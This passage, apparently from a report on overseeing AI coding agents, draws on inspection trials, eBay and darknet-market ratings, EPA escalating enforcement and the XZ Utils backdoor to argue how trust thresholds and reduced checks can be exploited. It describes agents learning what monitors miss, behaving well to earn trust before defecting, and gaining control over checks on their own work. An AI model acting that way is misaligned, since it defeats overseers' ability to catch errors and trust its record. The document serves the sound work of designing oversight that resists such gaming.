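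Training can have the same effect without shared memory. If the company rewards its next model for changes that passed review, the model may learn to write better code, but it may also learn whatever tends to get bad code past reviewers. Copies that have no memory and get no further training cannot learn a timetable, though they might still respond to a sign that a review is unlikely.

Faster learning also weakens the argument for inspecting less often. In the Chilean model, holding back inspections helps only while vendors are still learning, and a group of AI agents might finish learning in a day. After that, the company would do better to fix the weaknesses in its reviews than to review less often.

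An AI overseer can also check far more than a police force can. The Rajasthan police thought three checkpoints a week was the most a station could manage, and they ran only about 63% of those the researchers assigned. In Chile, unpredictable inspections cost 10% more because staff had to be on call. A program can easily pick changes at random, and a monitor can read every change. If it does, the agent has no inspection schedule to learn and can't move its activity to unchecked changes. The agent can still learn what the monitor fails to notice, as vendors learned that inspectors would accept "frozen" fish.

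The trials in Chile and Rajasthan measured average effects across hundreds of vendors and thousands of drivers, some of whom stopped breaking the rules while others evaded the checks. Copies of one AI model are likely to behave much more alike. A 5% check rate might deter all of them or none, so an overseer cannot expect the partial deterrence that was typical in those trials.

The Chilean researchers' way of measuring sales may be easier to apply to AI oversight than their results. The mystery shoppers imposed no fines, and the researchers never told Sernapesca which vendors had sold hake, so vendors had no chance to learn how to avoid the shoppers. A company could similarly send a random sample of accepted changes to a separate reviewer and keep the findings out of the agents' memory and training. If its ordinary checks report fewer violations over time while the reviewer finds as many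 as before, the agents have probably learned to pass the checks. The company would then have to change those checks without revealing which pieces of work had exposed the problem.

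## Records of markets, regulators and a software project

The trials in Chile and Rajasthan lasted a few months, and nobody in them could earn lighter checks. Records from online markets, environmental regulators and a software project cover years in which people and firms gained and lost trust through their conduct. The records show how behaviour changed around the times when trust was gained or lost, but they are weaker evidence of why it changed, because nobody assigned trust at random. They also include only the violations that somebody noticed.

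### Sellers on eBay after a first bad rating

Buyers on eBay pay before they can inspect the goods. Afterwards they can rate the seller positive, neutral or negative, and anyone can read a seller's full history. A seller with a good history is in much the same position as an upgraded agent, because customers will send money without checking much else.

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked sellers over time. When a seller received a first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%. Later negative ratings had much less effect on sales and arrived 25% faster than the first.

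An earlier version, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), describes the data in detail. The data cover 819 sellers of collectible coins, laptops and Beanie Babies (soft toys) active between October 2002 and March 2003. The median seller had 397 positive ratings and one negative. eBay did not keep old sales data, so the researchers used the number of ratings as a stand-in for the number of sales. They counted neutral ratings as negative because eBay users seemed to regard them that way.

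When a seller's sales fall after a bad rating, the rating may not be the cause, because worsening service could both reduce sales and lead to complaints. To test this, Cabral and Hortaçsu looked at 41 cases in which a buyer had clearly left a negative rating by mistake, beside a comment full of praise. Sales growth still fell, from about 14% to −12%. Nothing had gone wrong with those sales, so the negative ratings themselves probably caused the fall. The data don't show whether buyers stayed away or sellers offered fewer items because they expected buyers to stay away.

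Cabral and Hortaçsu conclude that later negatives arrived faster because the sellers had changed. They found little sign that buyers complain more readily about a seller who already has a bad mark. A student who compared pairs of complaints without knowing which came first judged the second to be nastier in 51% of cases, about what chance would produce. Buyers who left a first negative were also no more critical of other sellers than buyers who left later ones.

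Their preferred explanation is that even a bad seller works hard to protect a perfect record, because buyers can't distinguish that seller from a good one while the record lasts. After the first negative, buyers are fairly sure the seller is bad, so the seller has little reputation left to lose and makes less effort.

The trust-based defector in Perret and colleagues' game behaves worse once it has gained trust, but the eBay sellers behaved worse after losing it. Downgrading an agent could therefore lead to more violations unless the overseer also checks the agent more closely and lets it earn trust back.

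### The last sales before leaving

In January 2004 the researchers checked which of the 819 sellers were still trading. They found that 152 had made no transactions for 45 days, and eBay no longer recognised the account names of another 104. Among departed sellers whose ratings were still available, 4.38% of the last 25 ratings were negative, compared with 1.61% over their whole histories. In the most striking case, a seller with 22,755 positive ratings received 11 negatives in the last 25 sales.

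Deliberate exploitation would produce this pattern. A seller who has decided to leave no longer needs a good reputation, just as a player in the last round of a game no longer needs the other side's goodwill. The seller can take payment for faulty or nonexistent goods and leave before bad ratings affect sales.

A failing business would also produce a run of negative ratings followed by silence. Cabral and Hortaçsu give the example of a seller who has to move further from a shipping depot. Parcels arrive late, customers complain, and the seller eventually gives up. This seller leaves because of the complaints, rather than cheating customers because he already plans to leave. The researchers say that anecdotes point to cheating in many cases, but that separating the two explanations would take more research.

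Other details in the data suggest that sellers did not typically exploit a valuable reputation. Sellers with few positive ratings were the most likely to leave. The predicted chance was about 60% for a seller with three positives and about 20% for one with 55, so many of those who left had little reputation to exploit. Sellers who already had more negatives were also more likely to deteriorate sharply before leaving, which would be unexpected if they had been saving up a spotless record.

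The average increase is also small, with 1.1 negatives in the last 25 ratings instead of 0.4. If ten of the 152 inactive sellers had finished as badly as the one with 11 negatives, they would account for the whole increase, and the other 142 could have behaved as usual to the end.

Data on prices and listings might settle the question. A seller who plans to cheat has reason to list more items than usual, and more expensive ones, shortly before leaving, while a seller in difficulty would more likely list fewer. Cabral and Hortaçsu couldn't check this because they had no such data for past sales. A company investigating its own coding agent would have a better chance, since it can see which changes went wrong and what the agent stood to gain from each.

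An overseer who wants to limit the damage can act before knowing the cause, but the lifetime score won't warn them. Even after 11 bad ratings in 25 sales, negatives and neutrals made up only 0.6% of that seller's history. A cumulative-sum chart, which doesn't let an agent build up credit from past good ratings, would have signalled a problem within a few sales.

A seller's lifetime score may also mislead because it includes ratings earned as a buyer. Many sellers began by buying. On average, sales accounted for 46% of a seller's first 20 ratings and 81% of the last 20. Cabral and Hortaçsu mention anecdotal evidence that a good rating is easier to earn as a buyer, who mainly has to pay promptly, and that people reading a history do not distinguish buyer ratings from seller ratings. Some traders may have bought things to build a record easily, although a collector would naturally buy before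 selling anyway. An AI agent's record can mislead in the same way if most of it comes from tasks easier than those it will do once trusted.

### Vendors on anonymous markets

Vendors on anonymous online markets, who sell mostly illegal drugs, should be more tempted to cheat and leave, because a cheated buyer can't go to court and usually doesn't know who the vendor is. These markets use ratings much like eBay's.

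Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, studied whether vendors' ratings on eight anonymous online markets predicted how long the vendors would stay and how much they would earn. The markets operated at various times between 2011 and 2023, and the data contain about 16,000 vendor accounts and four million ratings.

Vendors with better ratings stayed longer. In seven of the eight markets, a remaining vendor with an extra point on the five-point rating scale had a 33% to 64% lower chance of leaving in any given week. The eighth market showed a similar difference, but it could have been due to chance. In five markets, vendors who also appeared on another market were less likely to leave, by about a third or more.

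These figures rely on hindsight, because each vendor's average included ratings from its final weeks. If a vendor's service collapsed just before it left, the collapse lowered the average. An overseer has to decide using only the ratings received so far.

Cuevas and Christin therefore also tried to forecast departures week by week. In most markets, the fifth of vendors with the lowest ratings at a given time left only slightly sooner than a random fifth. A statistical model that also used sales and listings did better. In every market, the vendors to which it gave the highest odds of leaving within a month left sooner than the other groups. The model's task was easier than a real forecast, since the researchers had trained it on some data from all eight markets. Even so, it was poor at predicting which individual vendors were about to leave.

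Ratings added even less to forecasts of wealth. The researchers predicted which earnings quartile a vendor would end up in, training their model on seven markets and testing it on the eighth. Without the vendor's revenue to date, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points. Without ratings, it fell by less than one point, but without both it fell by 27. Ratings therefore contained some useful information, but revenue provided most of it too. The overlap is unsurprising because the rating data included the number of ratings, which is close to the number of sales.

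The study provides little evidence about vendors who cheat before leaving. It treats a vendor as gone after the last sale that a buyer rated. That vendor may have retired, changed its name, been arrested, or taken money for a final batch of orders and sent nothing. Cuevas and Christin acknowledge that vendors leave for both harmless and harmful reasons, but their data do not separate the two. A finding that ratings predict departures poorly therefore does not show how well they predict fraud.

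Ratings would probably predict cheating badly. A vendor that means to cheat later has an incentive to serve customers well until then, and its average rating will hardly move once it starts cheating. If a vendor with 1,000 five-star ratings cheats 20 customers and each leaves one star, the average falls only to 4.92. Some vendors who planned to cheat also never got the chance because their market closed first, and the study counts every vendor still selling in a market's last two weeks as a survivor.

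### Polluters under escalating enforcement

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases how closely it checks factories and power plants on their compliance records. A plant with an unresolved violation of air pollution rules becomes a regular violator, and one with serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator". The system resembles Harrington's two-group model with a third group added.

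Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this escalation achieves. They used about 2.4 million quarterly observations of 107,705 plants in seven polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. The table gives their averages per quarter.

| Plant's status | Chance of an inspection | Average fine | Chance of a new recorded violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
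| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

A Texas oil refinery shows how a plant moves between groups. In 2011, after a few minor violations, workers closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak made the refinery a high priority violator. The following year, regulators fined it double the usual amount for a minor release. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

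A high priority violator has to resolve every outstanding violation before it can leave the group, however long it has behaved well. The EPA therefore restores trust when it has evidence that the plant has fixed the problem, whereas the longer downgrades in the coding example would end after a set number of changes, whether or not anything had improved.

Every group of plants in the data faced escalation, so the researchers could not compare plants with and without it. Instead, they built a model in which each plant decides when to invest in pollution control, and estimated the costs that best explained what plants had done. For about 96% of plants, the estimated cost of an investment was equivalent to a fine of $218,000 to $450,000. They then used the model to simulate other policies.

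In one simulation, the regulator charged the same fines to all violators in the same region and industry with similar potential for harm, and kept total fines unchanged. Pollution damage rose by 164%, from $1.5 million to $4.0 million per plant per quarter, and the share of plants that were high priority violators rose from 1.4% to 31%. In another simulation, the regulator again charged all violators alike but raised fines until pollution was no worse than before, which took 519% more in fines.

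Escalation works in the model because it concentrates the threat of heavy fines on plants that have not fixed their problems. A plant with a first violation can avoid them by investing, so the regulator seldom has to impose them. If the same total in fines is spread over all violators, a plant that lets its problems accumulate pays little more than one with a single violation, and many plants put off investing.

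In the simulation, doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by only about 3% and increased total fines by 13%. The difference between the groups was already large enough to motivate most plants that would respond at all.

The headline figures are uncertain. Given the standard errors Blundell and colleagues report, the increase in pollution damage could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to more than 300%. The researchers lacked detailed pollution data for most plants and could see only large investments, not small operational improvements. They also assumed that plants correctly understood how the EPA would treat them.

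The most important limitation for a threshold rule is that the simulations did not change the inspection policy. They removed the escalation of fines and the extra burden of the high priority label, such as bad publicity, but the simulated regulator still inspected violators more often. The results therefore support attaching penalties to a loss of trust, but do not show how often an overseer should check an agent in good standing.

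### XZ Utils

In the eBay data, nobody could tell whether a seller had planned to cheat. The evidence of planning is much stronger for XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. For years its main developer was Lasse Collin, who maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, gained control over releases, and then added a hidden back door.

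The dates in the table come from Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Tan sends a first small, harmless change to the project's mailing list |
| February 2022 | Collin accepts a code change from Tan for the first time |
| June 2022 | Collin describes Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| October 2022 | Tan joins the project's group on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
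| November 2022 | Bug reports start to go to Tan as well as Collin |
| December 2022 | Tan adds changes to the project directly |
| March 2023 | Tan publishes a release for the first time and redirects reports from a Google bug-finding service to Tan's own address |
| January 2024 | Tan gains control of the project's web page |
| February 2024 | Tan adds the back door and publishes it in version 5.6.0 |
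| March 2024 | Tan publishes a second version with the back door, and an engineer discovers it |

The step in December 2022 is the closest to an upgrade. The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone else's approval. Tan's record, Collin's shortage of time and pressure from other people all contributed to the decision. Collin had not set a threshold in advance, such as a number of good changes.

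From April to June 2022, accounts under the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the mailing list that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to hand it over. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems and other matters had limited what he could do. Cox notes that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, and thinks someone probably created them to win Tan more control.

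These accounts are the main reason to believe that Tan's good work was strategic from an early stage. The early changes look harmless even in retrospect, so without the accounts one could as easily imagine an honest volunteer who later changed sides or whose identity someone else took over.

Tan added the back door nearly 14 months after first making changes directly, a wait about as long as Tan had needed to gain that access. An overseer who watched a newly trusted contributor closely for six months and then relaxed would have seen nothing obviously wrong. Some changes from 2023 now look like preparation, but Cox points out that they could have been innocent on their own.

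Each new right also made Tan harder to check. By the spring of 2023, Tan could change the code, publish it and receive the reports from an outside service that checked it for faults. In the coding example, this would be like the company upgrading its agent and also letting it read the monitor's reports first. A project can avoid this by deciding on each right separately and never giving an agent control over the checks on its own work.

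In *xz backdoor*, a statement on the project's website, Collin (who uses the name Larhzu) writes that Tan had access only to what the project kept on GitHub. Collin had kept control of the main website and separate copies of the code, which Tan could not access. Tan could still carry out the attack by creating and signing the release files that other people installed, but Collin was able to rebuild the project in a place Tan had never controlled.

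### How the back door came to light

Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor in XZ Utils after noticing odd behaviour over several weeks on computers running a test version of Debian, a widely used form of Linux. Freund was not reviewing XZ Utils at the time. Logging in to the computers remotely took an unusual amount of processing power, and a tool for finding memory errors produced warnings. Logins were also taking longer (Hackaday, *Security Alert*, 2024). In the message that made the discovery public, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund describes first suspecting Debian's own copy of the program, then finding that the source was the original project.

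Freund warned Debian privately on March 28 and the public a day later, 34 days after the first release containing the back door. By then it had reached test versions of the Linux systems Debian and Fedora. The back door would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

The back door was found largely by luck. The program's users had an interest in finding it, and anyone could read most of the code, but it was discovered because one person was annoyed enough by a slowdown to investigate. A better-made back door might not have caused one. An overseer should therefore watch for unexplained changes in speed, cost or errors as well as reviewing an agent's work, because noticing them doesn't require knowing what a violation will look like. These signs are a poor substitute for review, though, since an attacker may leave none.

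Tan had a long record of useful changes, and an average over all of Tan's changes would still look good today. Like the enemy in Sobel's model, Tan used up a good reputation on one attack with very high stakes.

### What the records leave out

The XZ Utils attack shows that a patient attacker can earn trust this way, but not how common such attacks are. Cox describes it as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. If only one in ten such attacks comes to light, one known case would suggest about ten in total. But nobody knows the true fraction, or how many contributors gained similar rights and never abused them, so the case gives no basis for estimating the chance that a particular contributor, or AI agent, is such an attacker.

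The eBay data leave out two groups of sellers. Sellers entered the sample only if they were active at some point between October 2002 and March 2003, so anyone who had cheated and left before then is missing. The analysis of final ratings also leaves out the 104 sellers whose accounts had vanished by 2004, and if eBay had closed some of those accounts for fraud, that analysis omits the worst outcomes. Cabral and Hortaçsu repeated part of their analysis using only sellers who had joined after data collection began. Second negative ratings still arrived faster than first ones, but only 20 of these sellers had received two.

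Many bad sales also went unrated. In the sales that the researchers could match to ratings data, buyers left a rating only about 41% of the time. A buyer who left a negative rating had a 40% chance of getting one in return from the seller, which gave dissatisfied buyers a reason not to leave a rating. The share of negative ratings is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of bad sales, and it could be too low for the sellers whose retaliation buyers feared most.

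A company would create the first kind of gap if it deleted the records of AI agents it had withdrawn after serious failures. The remaining records would look better with every withdrawal, even if new agents were no safer. The company should keep the old records and include them when it estimates how often similar agents go wrong after an upgrade.

Differences in check rates distort records in another way. In the EPA data, high priority violators had a new recorded violation in 9.3% of quarters and plants in compliance in 0.3%, a ratio of about 29 to 1. But the EPA inspected high priority violators almost five times as often. If all recorded violations came from inspections, about 24% of inspections of high priority violators found one, compared with about 4% for plants in compliance, a ratio of only about 6 to 1. This calculation is rough because plants report some violations themselves and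 inspectors don't choose plants at random. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent difference between plants with good and bad records comes from how often the EPA inspected them.

A threshold rule creates this distortion because it reduces checks on the agents it trusts. Suppose two coding agents both get 1% of their changes wrong, but the second has passed the trust threshold, so the company reviews only 5% of its changes and all of the first agent's. Over 1,000 changes from each, the engineer will find about ten mistakes by the first agent and, on average, half a mistake by the second. Judging by these totals, the trusted agent would seem 20 times as reliable, and the decision to trust it would seem correct. Dividing the mistakes found by the number of changes reviewed gives 1% for both. The company can do this only if it logs every check, including those that found nothing, and the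 comparison is fair only if the engineer picked the 5% at random.
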